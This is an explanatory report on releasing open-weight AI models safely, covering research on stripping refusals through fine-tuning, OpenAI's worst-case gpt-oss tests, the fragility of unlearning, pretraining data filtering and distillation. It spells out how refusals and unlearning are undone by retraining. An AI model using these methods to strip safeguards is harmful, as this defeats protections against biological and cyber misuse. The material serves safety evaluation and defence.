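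Meta's public statements suggest that it meant to publish some version of Spark. The Decoder reported at the launch that Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, had "plans to open-source future versions", and it linked the closed release to Meta's need to earn back its spending. By the time Glimmer was released, Wang had said that Spark 1.2 would have an open-weight version, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2*.

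The April finding does not explain why Meta judged Spark Open fit for release in October. Spark 1.1 was also "high risk" in chemistry and biology without safeguards, and Spark 1.2 is a later model in the same line. Meta says that Spark Open met the release thresholds in what it now calls its Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. The added safety training may have brought the model under the old threshold, or Meta may have changed how it assesses open weights. Outsiders cannot tell which from the announcement, and the difference matters because anyone who downloads the weights can try to train the refusals away.

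## What further training can draw out after release

The published test scores of an open-weight model describe the model as its developer released it. People who download it can train it to stop refusing, teach it new skills, and connect it to tools that did not exist when the developer ran the tests. In the invented example, Heron-Legal scored 15 in chemistry as downloaded and 75 after $5,000 of training, so publishing only the first score would badly mislead readers. Tse and colleagues regard ordinary question-and-answer tests as only a lower bound on a model's worst-case abilities, and they consider testing after hostile fine-tuning necessary before an open-weight release.

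### What refusals hide at different sizes

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much refusals conceal in five of Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion weights. They removed the refusals with published methods and tested each model before and after. Their measure is

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance,

where accuracy is the share of correct answers on WMDP, the multiple-choice test that Meta later used for its Muse models, and compliance is the share of openly harmful requests that the model helps with. The safety gap is the rise in this product once the refusals are gone. A model with 80% accuracy whose compliance went from 5% to 95% would move from 0.04 to 0.76.

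Accuracy on the biology questions ranged from about 55% in the smallest model to 85% in the largest, and removing the refusals hardly changed it. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful requests, while the altered ones complied with up to 95%. The original models therefore looked about equally safe at every size, except for the 70-billion-weight model, which complied far more often than the rest. The gap between the original and altered models widened with size because the larger models knew more. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models showed the same pattern.

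Raw accuracy understates the gap between small and large models because guessing among four options already gives 25%. A rough correction, (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75, turns the smallest model's 55% into 40% and the largest model's 85% into 80%. By this estimate, the largest model could answer about twice as many questions as the smallest without guessing.

Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can overstate the danger, because the WMDP questions are themselves harmless and a model that picks the right option may still answer a dangerous request poorly. Fine-tuning to remove refusals also lowered the quality of answers to ordinary trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though a method that edits the weights without training left quality almost unchanged.

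Few developers seem to have checked for this at the time. As of July 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues had found no sign in public documents that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their open models with the safeguards removed.

### How OpenAI trained gpt-oss for the worst case

OpenAI did run such a test before it published the gpt-oss models in August 2025, and the test went beyond removing refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, another risk that OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from a worrying level and would remain so after a little more training.

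They assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of several million dollars, who could not train a model of this class from scratch. They mainly used reinforcement learning, run on OpenAI's own training system. One stage rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without lowering its general scores. They also trained it on expert material and web searching for biology, and on hacking exercises for cybersecurity.

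OpenAI tested whether the resulting model would reach "High", the level at which its safety framework requires strong safeguards. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices real help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they would have had anyway. OpenAI also tested how far the model would exceed those that people could already use. It compared the model with a version of o3 without refusals, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had rated o3, a private model, below High.

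OpenAI's four internal biology tests gave the following results. The expert scores come from people with doctorates in relevant fields.

| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss and the experts | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below | Within the margin of error |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80% (consensus) | Below | One point above | Level with Kimi K2 |
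| Errors in published protocols | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above |

The first row shows how much a released model's score can understate its ability. The released gpt-oss scored zero on the long questions because it refused them all, while the fine-tuned version beat the experts. The protocol tests are closer to laboratory work, and the model fell short on them even after training aimed at that skill. In OpenAI's model card, o3 leads on the last three tests in the table, including tacit knowledge. Wallace and colleagues tested a slightly earlier version of gpt-oss, and a one-point lead is well within the noise.

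SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, ran four more tests, including three that Meta later used on Muse Glimmer. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access. So "below o3" fairly summarizes OpenAI's own tests but slightly overstates the gap in these. SecureBio still judged o3 more reliable and thorough in its wider assessment, which included hands-on probing.

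Training improved hacking much less. On professional-level exercises, the fine-tuned model finished 3 percentage points behind o3, and its improvement over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. In five simulated computer networks, where a model has to chain several steps into a complete attack, no model succeeded unaided. The paper implies that hints led to some successes, while the model card reports none even with hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so training had no refusals to remove. Web access hardly helped. Most failures came from general faults such as misjudging time limits or abandoning a promising approach too early.

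An attacker could also simply try again many times. To estimate the effect, Wallace and colleagues fitted a variant of the pass@k formula for repeated attempts,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where the added exponent α allows for repeated attempts failing in the same way. If α were 0.5, for example, 100 attempts would be worth only 10 independent ones. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. That might be practical for someone searching a copy of a program for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably alert its owner.

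### How much weight the gpt-oss result can bear

OpenAI concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either area and that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities of open models. OpenAI reports that on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model, without any special training, came near the fine-tuned gpt-oss.

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the other open models, which it ran without web access in its internal tests. It also looked at Perplexity's Deep Research, a search product apparently built on DeepSeek R1, to estimate what web access might add. The uneven comparison makes gpt-oss look riskier relative to the other models than it is, since similar training might have improved Kimi K2 too. OpenAI's finding that the release added little risk is therefore more secure than a finding of large added risk would have been. When Wallace and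 colleagues compared the models as shipped, without web access, another open model did about as well as gpt-oss on most of the tests.

Outsiders have less basis for judging whether the model was below High. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, nine of which OpenAI adopted. OpenAI only partly met the recommendation to publish clear criteria for High. It replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Readers can therefore see that the model fell short of experts on several tests, but not what scores would have led OpenAI to rate it High.

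Test scores are also an imperfect guide to what someone could do in a laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends testing after hostile fine-tuning but warns that accuracy on written tasks may not predict success in practical lab work. The review also notes that scores can be too high when test questions resemble a model's training material. OpenAI tried to address this by having scientists write up procedures they had used themselves and that were not available online.

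### The Inkling models

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, followed OpenAI's example in 2026 with its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. According to the company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, it fine-tuned variants of both to comply with harmful requests and tested them on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge. The variants gave no new uplift and were comparable to existing open-weight models. FAR.AI, the research organisation behind the Safety Gap Toolkit, separately tested Inkling for dangerous abilities and found none that would add meaningfully to what open models already allowed.

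The post gives no scores, so readers can't tell whether Inkling was far behind the best open models or level with them. It describes training the variants to comply, as in the first stage of OpenAI's procedure, but doesn't mention training them to be better at biology or hacking. Compliance training can reveal what a model refuses to say, but the cybersecurity part of the gpt-oss study shows that a model may have no refusals to remove. A variant trained only to comply would then score about the same as the original. Inkling's result is good evidence about the knowledge behind its refusals but weaker evidence about how far a determined specialist could improve it.

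### A floor under later results

A developer's best effort shows that the file can reach at least a certain score, but someone with better data, more computing power or newer methods may go higher. Wallace and colleagues list reasons to expect this in their own case. Their training data was fairly small and left gaps, their tools were basic, and they did not try further pretraining, which might teach the model facts that reinforcement learning does not.

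An early attempt to estimate how much room such methods leave comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed techniques that people apply to a finished model, such as giving it a web browser, and expressed each gain as the extra training computation that would have had the same effect:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

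C is the computation used to train the model, and C′ is what a model without the technique would need to match the improved score. For most techniques, C′ was more than five times C, and for some it was more than twenty times. In one case, a model with 6.7 billion weights was trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It then outscored GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic, though GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train. The extra training took about 0.1% of the computation already spent on the smaller model.

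Fine-tuning for these techniques typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the computation behind GPT-4, and 1% of that is $500,000, well within the budget of the attacker OpenAI imagined. But they worked from other people's published results and had little confidence in any single estimate. The gains were often confined to one kind of task, and nobody knew how far the gains from different techniques would add up.

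The figures also come from a time when people added these techniques to models after release. By 2025 developers were building many of them in, and gpt-oss could already reason step by step and use a browser at release. Its published scores therefore already include much of the gain that Davidson and colleagues measured, and applying their multiples to those scores would count that gain twice.

A newer experiment, reported in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), found substantial gains from very little computation. The researchers limited themselves to eight hours on a single data-centre chip, which would cost $24 at an assumed $3 an hour, and used no outside knowledge or help from a stronger model. They improved a hacking agent built on an open Qwen model with 32 billion weights by letting it retry, work longer, revise its own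 instructions and methods, or train on its own successes. Within that budget, its success rate on 36 exercises rose by more than 40% of its starting value, equivalent to a rise from 50% to over 70%.

OpenAI made only tiny gains in the same field with far more money, but the starting points were different. The 36 exercises came from a competition for high-school students, whereas OpenAI measured its gain on professional ones. OpenAI had also already put gpt-oss through extensive reinforcement learning, and its scores counted an exercise as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded. None of the several further methods it tried added more than 4 points. How much later work can add seems to depend on how much the developer has already done, so a lower bound from a thorough test is probably closer to the model's upper limit than one from a quick test.

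Longer runs may also raise the lower bound on a model's measured capability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models solved about 8% of its cyber tasks only when it raised the limit on their working text from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the larger limit than older ones.

A developer also cannot test in advance how much a model would gain from better teachers. Wallace and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the best models were still well below expert hackers. By April 2026, Anthropic had reported that its Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, according to Thinking Machines. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss on successful solutions from a precursor of o3, the model's hacking scores did not improve. This suggests that its own limits mattered more than the quality of the examples.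 Nobody appears to have published the same test with a much stronger teacher.

Davidson and colleagues suggested a "safety buffer", in which developers apply protective measures before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. If the dangerous score were 70 and later methods might add 10 points, the developer would act at 60. For a hosted model, the buffer only has to last until the next review, but for an open-weight release it has to last as long as people find the model worth improving. No study here gives a reliable way to work out how large that buffer must be.

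### Whether most misusers could do the same

Most people who want to misuse a model, however, have far less skill and money than its developer. Wallace and colleagues point out that assembling some of their biology data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. OpenAI also used methods and data that outsiders do not have. The capability that a test on this scale draws out may therefore be well above anything a typical misuser could reach, in which case the test would overstate the danger they pose.

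The reply is stronger for biology than for cybersecurity. OpenAI's main concern in biology is help for novices, so their lack of skill matters a good deal. In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic harm to come from advanced groups that use AI to expand existing operations. Those groups have skilled staff, and some have large budgets.

Misusers also don't have to do the training themselves. Wallace and colleagues note that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models. Once one skilled person publishes such a version, it joins P, the stock of public material, and someone with no budget can download it. In *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) foresaw this kind of spread growing wider. They described techniques that make fine-tuning cheaper, including one that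 cut its memory needs 15-fold, and others that let many people share the cost or combine models they have trained separately. They thought cheaper fine-tuning would also help defenders, but expected the net effect to favour attackers.

Someone who publishes altered weights need not mean any harm. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for its own research and then releases the weights. OpenAI's threat model did not cover this scenario, and METR was not asked to assess it. Dombrowski and colleagues tested a milder version of the problem, in which fine-tuning on harmless examples can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals.

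Models with their refusals removed spread readily through publication, because removing refusals is cheap and many hobbyists want such models. An attacker who had spent several million dollars on specialist training, however, would have little reason to give the result away. The realistic worry about low-skilled users is therefore that they will get a model without refusals, plus whatever specialised versions legitimate companies choose to publish.

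### Abilities in the file and abilities in the new data

A model may score higher after fine-tuning because the training drew out an ability it already had, or because it learned something from the new data. Only in the first case was the ability in the release. If an outsider trains Wren on a chemistry textbook and it then answers chemistry questions, its answers probably come mostly from the textbook, and the result is little evidence about Heron.

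The Safety Gap Toolkit separates a model's knowledge from its refusals fairly cleanly. Dombrowski and colleagues scored accuracy from the probabilities a model gave to the four answer options, so a model could score well even on questions it would have refused to answer. Removing the refusals left accuracy almost unchanged, so the knowledge must already have been in the released weights. This fits the idea that fine-tuning often changes a model's behavior only superficially and leaves its underlying abilities in place.

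The biology result for gpt-oss is more mixed. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to removing refusals and to the browser. The capability exposed by removing refusals was already in the released weights. The information the model looked up was on the web, where people could have found it without gpt-oss, although the skill of finding and using it belongs partly to the model. The expert data added a further improvement, and OpenAI did not publish that data with the weights.

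Wei and colleagues barred outside knowledge from their experiment because it would have made it unclear whether the risk came from the model or the other source. The model improved by making its own attempts and learning which of them had worked. The experiment is therefore a better guide to what was already in the weights, although training on successes can also add some skill.

Some developers of biological foundation models, which learn from biological data such as DNA sequences, leave dangerous material out of the training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that fine-tuning and probing may still recover the abilities this was meant to prevent. Fine-tuning could put the missing material back, in which case the release disclosed little of it. A probe only reads the model's internal values, so when one succeeds, much of the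 relevant information was probably already in the released weights.

A developer with access to both the training data and the comparison models can estimate how much of a score increase came from the data and how much was already in the weights. Suppose training Heron-Legal to comply, with no chemistry in the data, raises its chemistry score from 15 to 65, and adding chemistry data raises it to 75. The same chemistry data raises the best unrelated open model from 40 to 50. The data therefore adds about 10 points to either model's score, and the other 50 points of Heron-Legal's rise reflect capability already in its weights. Heron-Legal scores 25 points higher than the unrelated model with or without the chemistry data, so the release added 25 points to what open models could already do.

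The estimate is less straightforward if the same data helps one model much more than the other. Heron-Legal might gain 20 points from chemistry data that gave the unrelated model only 10, because Heron's pretraining on engineering manuals had better prepared it to learn the subject. The data would then explain about half of the gain, and the rest would come from something Heron-Legal inherited from Heron.

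## What can be kept out of a released model

Suppose Heron's developer wants to publish Heron-Legal without releasing Heron's chemistry ability. It can change the model to hide that ability, or it can try to produce a model that never had it. Both models might score 15 on a chemistry test, but retraining affects them differently. Training on data that contains no chemistry can restore the hidden ability, but a model that never had it would need to learn it from chemistry material.

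Developers have three main ways to withhold an ability. They can train the model to refuse, try to erase the knowledge (unlearning), or leave the relevant material out of pretraining.

### Refusal and unlearning

Dombrowski and colleagues' tests of open models showed that refusal training hides an ability but does not remove it. Thinking Machines likewise does not count refusals as a durable safeguard for an open-weight release.

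Unlearning is meant to go further. The developer collects a forget set, which covers the unwanted subject, and a retain set, which covers what the model should still know. A simple method called gradient difference then minimises

L = L_retain − L_forget,

where each term measures how badly the model predicts text from that set. Training keeps the error low on the retain set and drives it up on the forget set. Another widely used method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), pushes the model's internal values in a random direction whenever the text concerns the unwanted subject.

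*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a test that Deeb and Roger (2024) devised to check whether unlearning has removed the knowledge from a model. The tester divides the unwanted facts into two groups, T and V, unlearns both, then retrains the model on T alone and asks about V. If the facts are people's birthdays, for example, learning one person's birthday does not help the model guess another's, so if the birthdays in V come back, they must still have been in the weights. With the best unlearning methods of the time, recovery rates exceeded 88%.

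Newer results are no more encouraging. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model unlearned hazardous knowledge through a method called RMU, then regained most of the hazardous ability after retraining on as few as 10 unrelated examples. The experimenters concluded that unlearning was about as fragile as ordinary safety training, because both mainly obscure knowledge. According to the survey, at least one common method leaves the weights at a point where small changes can undo the unlearning.

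*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tested one new and two older unlearning methods on a model with 7 billion weights. After 200 steps of retraining, nearly all of the model's performance on the WMDP biology questions had returned. The new method held up best against training on general Wikipedia text, but not against training on related documents. A developer that hosts the model can reapply the unlearning with little compute after each round of fine-tuning, but it can't do this for copies that people have downloaded.

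### Leaving material out of pretraining

O'Brien and colleagues tested the third approach by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One model saw all the data, and the others saw versions without text on biology that might help someone make a weapon. The full filter had two stages:

1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subjects. A program searched the training data for these terms and passed any document with fewer than two of them. About 92% of pretraining documents went through at this stage.
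2. A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, judged the rest and rejected those that seemed to be about the unwanted subjects.

The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the word search had flagged, 8.4% of the pretraining documents. Even with the second stage, filtering took about a day and a half on 80 data-centre chips, less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model.

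A model can score 46% on the WMDP biology questions by always choosing the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second version of the test, in which the model rated each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models scored near chance on this version, with no apparent loss of general knowledge.

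They then trained the models on the unwanted material. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, while earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Training on Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' biothreat scores. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. This is what one would expect if the filtered models lacked the knowledge and the circuit-broken models still had it but did not express it.

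The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

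O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the passage can also read it, so the model may add little. Their test can't show how much it adds, because they asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the summary at hand. The test shows that a filtered model can read a paper, but not whether it could combine several papers to work out something its user could not have.

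They also tried adding false documents about the unwanted subjects to the training data, hoping to teach the model wrong answers. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores on those subjects.

### The cost of putting knowledge back

Three hundred million tokens is about 0.05% of the training data for O'Brien and colleagues' models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such retraining run would cost about $50 in computing time. Someone with $5,000 could easily afford that, provided that the data is ready to use.

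O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be an attacker's main obstacle. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they are a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous material, which might be much harder to assemble. But nobody knows how much of that effort an attacker would need. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) ran a short test on O'Brien and colleagues' models and found that most of the filtered model's resistance to tampering disappeared. They present this as a limit on what filtering can guarantee, not as proof that filtering is useless.

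When the filtered material is easy to obtain, the need for data does not prevent someone from retraining a model on it. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models, which learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins, and left out proteins from viruses. The largest model had 3 billion weights. Filtering made the models worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. Retraining on the missing sequences restored the lost performance, and the most expensive case cost between $47 and $79. A model 20 times larger took roughly 30 to 80 times as much computation to restore, though much of the increase arises because each training step takes more computation in a larger model.

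Filtering whole documents also misses useful fragments in harmless documents. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from English web pages that quoted French text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

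The token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did, so filtering out a subject need not stop a model from recognising what it should refuse. A developer can therefore combine filtering with refusal training.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added active suppression to document filtering. After every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had removed. The table compares their models of about 1 billion weights. Loss is higher when a model gives the correct answer a lower probability. The loss columns show the increase over an unfiltered model before any retraining. The last column shows how much medical text each model had to be retrained on to predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered model.

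| Method | Added loss, medical questions | Added loss, biology questions | Retraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

RMU did the most damage to medical answers at first but added very little resistance to retraining. Suppression during pretraining increased the retraining needed about twentyfold, and the advantage grew with model size.

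The filtered model here resisted only 0.10 million tokens, compared with 300 million for O'Brien and colleagues' models. Much of the gap probably comes from how resistance was measured. A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel, which can't contain much of medicine. The model may mostly have learned how medical papers are written, which is enough to predict their text better. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models on factual questions, which better show whether dangerous knowledge has returned.

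### Distilling an unlearned model

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that two models can behave almost identically and still learn the same material at very different speeds. They pretrained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to give the same probabilities as the English-only model on text in both languages, until their outputs were nearly indistinguishable. When they trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster.

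They also trained a randomly initialized network to imitate the English-only model. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. This network and the bilingual model had both learned to give the same outputs, so the difference in how fast they learned Korean must have come from their starting weights. The bilingual model had retained its Korean ability, although its answers no longer showed it.

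Developers rarely have a model that never saw the unwanted material, so Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model as the teacher instead:

1. They took a model with both wanted and unwanted abilities and suppressed the unwanted ones with an ordinary unlearning method.
2. They created a student with the same architecture and random weights.
3. They trained the student to match the unlearned model's probabilities on pretraining text, which did not need labels.
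4. They retrained the student on the unwanted material and measured how quickly it learned.

Step 3 leaves behind any knowledge still hidden in the teacher's weights, because the student receives only the teacher's outputs. One of the unlearning methods, maximum entropy, trains the teacher to give every token about the same probability on the unwanted subject. If the teacher has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and gives each one a probability of 1/100,000 after a Korean phrase, the student learns almost nothing about which Korean word comes next.

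Lee and colleagues tested this on Korean with models of 100 million weights, and on multiplication and division with models of 300 million. They retrained each model for 500 steps at each of ten learning rates and reported the most successful attack. The students relearned much more slowly than the unlearned teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

How well the student resisted relearning depended on how well its teacher had unlearned. In arithmetic, the teacher treated with maximum entropy still solved 80% of addition and subtraction problems but only 1.3% of multiplication and division problems. The RMU teacher solved 62% and 6.8%, and its student resisted relearning less well.

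Training a fresh student is expensive. A cheaper version, called UNDO, starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model and repairs it by distillation. If θ is the set of unlearned weights and N is random noise, the student starts from

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN.

At α = 0 this is the unlearned model itself, and at α = 1 and β = 1 it is a random network. The larger α is, the more training the student needs and the less hidden knowledge survives. Lee and colleagues measured robustness as

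(P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned),

where each P is a model's score on the unwanted task after an attack. If retraining brings the unlearned model to 80%, the filtered one to 20% and the UNDO model to 35%, the robustness is (35 − 80) / (20 − 80) = 75%.

At its strongest setting, UNDO matched a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computation. It required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires sorting all of it.

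There is less evidence for realistic models. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, to remove the knowledge tested by the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions. They shrank its weights by a quarter and added no noise, so this student was far from fresh. UNDO slowed relearning in both subjects, but the model's score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained the student too little, since the repair used only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining. Tests of wholly fresh students have gone only up to 300 million weights and 500 steps of retraining, compared with 6.9 billion weights and 10,000 steps in the filtering experiment.

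### Choosing between a fine-tuned and a distilled release

These results favour Wren over Heron-Legal if the developer wants to keep Heron's chemistry private. Each method applies differently to the two releases.

| Method | Heron-Legal (fine-tuned copy) | Wren (distilled student) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Hides Heron's chemistry | Hides whatever chemistry Wren has |
| Unlearning | Suppresses Heron's chemistry, but retraining can revive it | Has the same weakness, with less to revive |
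| Filtering | Requires pretraining Heron again | Possible when the developer pretrains Wren |
| Unlearning before distillation | Does not apply | Leaves behind much of what the teacher still hides |

The developer could train a private copy of Heron to unlearn chemistry, then use that copy as Wren's teacher. Lee and colleagues note that this adds little cost if the developer was going to distil the model anyway. A developer that had planned only to fine-tune would have to spend much more, and the student would probably also lose some of Heron's other abilities.

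Removing chemistry from Heron through unlearning would not be enough to keep it out of Wren as the developer built it. Lee and colleagues' students learned everything from their teachers, but Wren was pretrained on public text before it saw any of Heron's answers. If that text included chemistry, Wren learned some of it there. The developer would need to filter Wren's pretraining data too, or train Wren from the start on Heron's output probabilities after the unlearning. A student that began as a pruned copy of Heron would be riskier, because it would inherit some of the weights that still hold the hidden chemistry.

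An outsider could still train a well-filtered Wren to do chemistry after release, but the ability would come mostly from the outsider's material, so the release would disclose little of Heron's chemistry ability. If Heron-Legal regained its chemistry ability after training on a few examples unrelated to chemistry, that ability would have come from Heron.

### Which abilities a developer can separate

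All of this assumes that a developer can remove the dangerous ability without ruining the rest of the model. Thinking Machines hypothesizes that this is possible for much of the dangerous knowledge in biology. That knowledge depends partly on specific findings, such as which reagents and conditions work in a procedure, which a model learns from particular documents and would not get from reasoning alone. The company presents this as an open research question and acknowledges that dangerous and ordinary knowledge may be too hard to separate cleanly.

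In Glarou and Jaggi's table, document filtering aimed at medicine also raised the loss on biology questions, by about a third as much as on medical ones. The loss on general questions barely changed. A developer that filtered out dangerous chemistry might therefore have to accept a model that is somewhat worse at ordinary chemistry.

Filtering also seems to work better on some targets than others. Casper and colleagues conclude from the work so far that it can build lasting safeguards when it removes a whole scientific field, but not when it targets a narrow topic within one. It does little against general tendencies such as toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts that few documents contain to answer a technical question, but needs no special knowledge to be toxic. Results depend on how the filtering is done, too. Casper and colleagues point out that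 Wallace and colleagues found one version ineffective on gpt-oss, and that developers seldom publish enough detail for outsiders to see why filtering worked in one model and failed in another.

Offensive cyber skill is harder to keep out. Casper and colleagues describe it as closely intertwined with defensive skill, and leave open whether filtering can limit one without the other. To fix a flaw, a programmer has to understand the code and find the flaw, as an attacker does. A developer could leave out documents about particular attacks, but it could hardly leave out programming if it wants to sell the model to programmers. UNDO succeeded on the WMDP cybersecurity questions, but those questions test facts about security rather than the ability to break into a system.

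A model that reasons well enough might also work out what the developer removed. Lee and colleagues' arithmetic models lost multiplication but kept addition, which is enough to find 7 × 8 by adding seven eights. Their small models did not recover multiplication this way, but a model that reasons at length might. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that language models can piece together facts from hints scattered across their training data, and ask whether dangerous abilities could emerge from data that a filter had judged harmless.

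As Maiwald and colleagues increased the size of their protein models from 8 million to 3 billion weights, the unfiltered models became better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. The filtered models, which saw no viral proteins in training, improved 36% as much. That estimate is rough, with a range of 13% to 60%, but it suggests that general knowledge of proteins partly makes up for the missing data. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models still widened as the models grew, and Rathi and Radford found the same with medical text. Neither experiment used models that reason step by step, so the trend may not hold for today's strongest models.

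Reasoning is likely to help least with facts that only an experiment can establish. A model might narrow the conditions under which a laboratory procedure could work, but someone would still have to run the experiment or find the paper that reports the result.

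## How developers decide whether to release a derivative

After a developer removes or hides the abilities it wants to withhold, it has to decide whether the remaining model is fit to publish. OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines have each explained how they made this decision for a recent open-weight model. Their tests differ, but each company has to decide correctly before release.

### Published weights cannot be recalled

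A site such as Hugging Face can delete a file, but people who have already downloaded it can still share it. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which the company Mistral released over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. Legal demands for removal probably work better against large models, because their users are more likely to depend on commercial data centres. A small student model like Wren would therefore be harder to withdraw than the much larger Heron-Legal.

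Altered copies of released models also spread. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under "abliterated", a term for models altered to stop refusing requests.

An invented calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose Heron's developer sees a 15% chance that Wren will prove harmful. A harmless release is worth 20 units to society, and a harmful one costs 80. Publishing today is worth

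0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 80 = 5,

so on average it does more good than harm. But suppose the developer could host Wren safely for a year first, at the cost of 2 units of benefit, and learn for certain whether it is harmful. It would then publish only a harmless Wren, which is worth 0.85 × 18 = 15.3. The gain comes entirely from what the developer learns. If it learned nothing and published anyway, the value would be 3.3, less than that of publishing at once.

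### OpenAI's two questions

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI found that the larger model, as shipped, was below "High" in all three kinds of risk that the company tracks. It then asked two further questions:

1. Could attackers fine-tune the model to reach High in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity?
2. Would releasing it significantly advance what open models can do in biology?

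OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the fine-tuning tests, and the company answered no to both questions. The answer about fine-tuning depends on whether OpenAI set the High threshold correctly and whether its simulated attack was about as strong as a real one. The answer about other open models depends on which models OpenAI compared and how hard it tried to draw out their capabilities. That comparison covered only biology, so OpenAI's conclusion about cyber risk rested on the High threshold alone.

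Because both answers were no, the decision does not show what OpenAI would do if they differed. A model could be below High but far ahead of every other open model, so publishing it would give everyone new abilities that OpenAI does not regard as severe. Another could reach High without surpassing what was already public. NTIA had warned about this second case in 2024, arguing that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another one.

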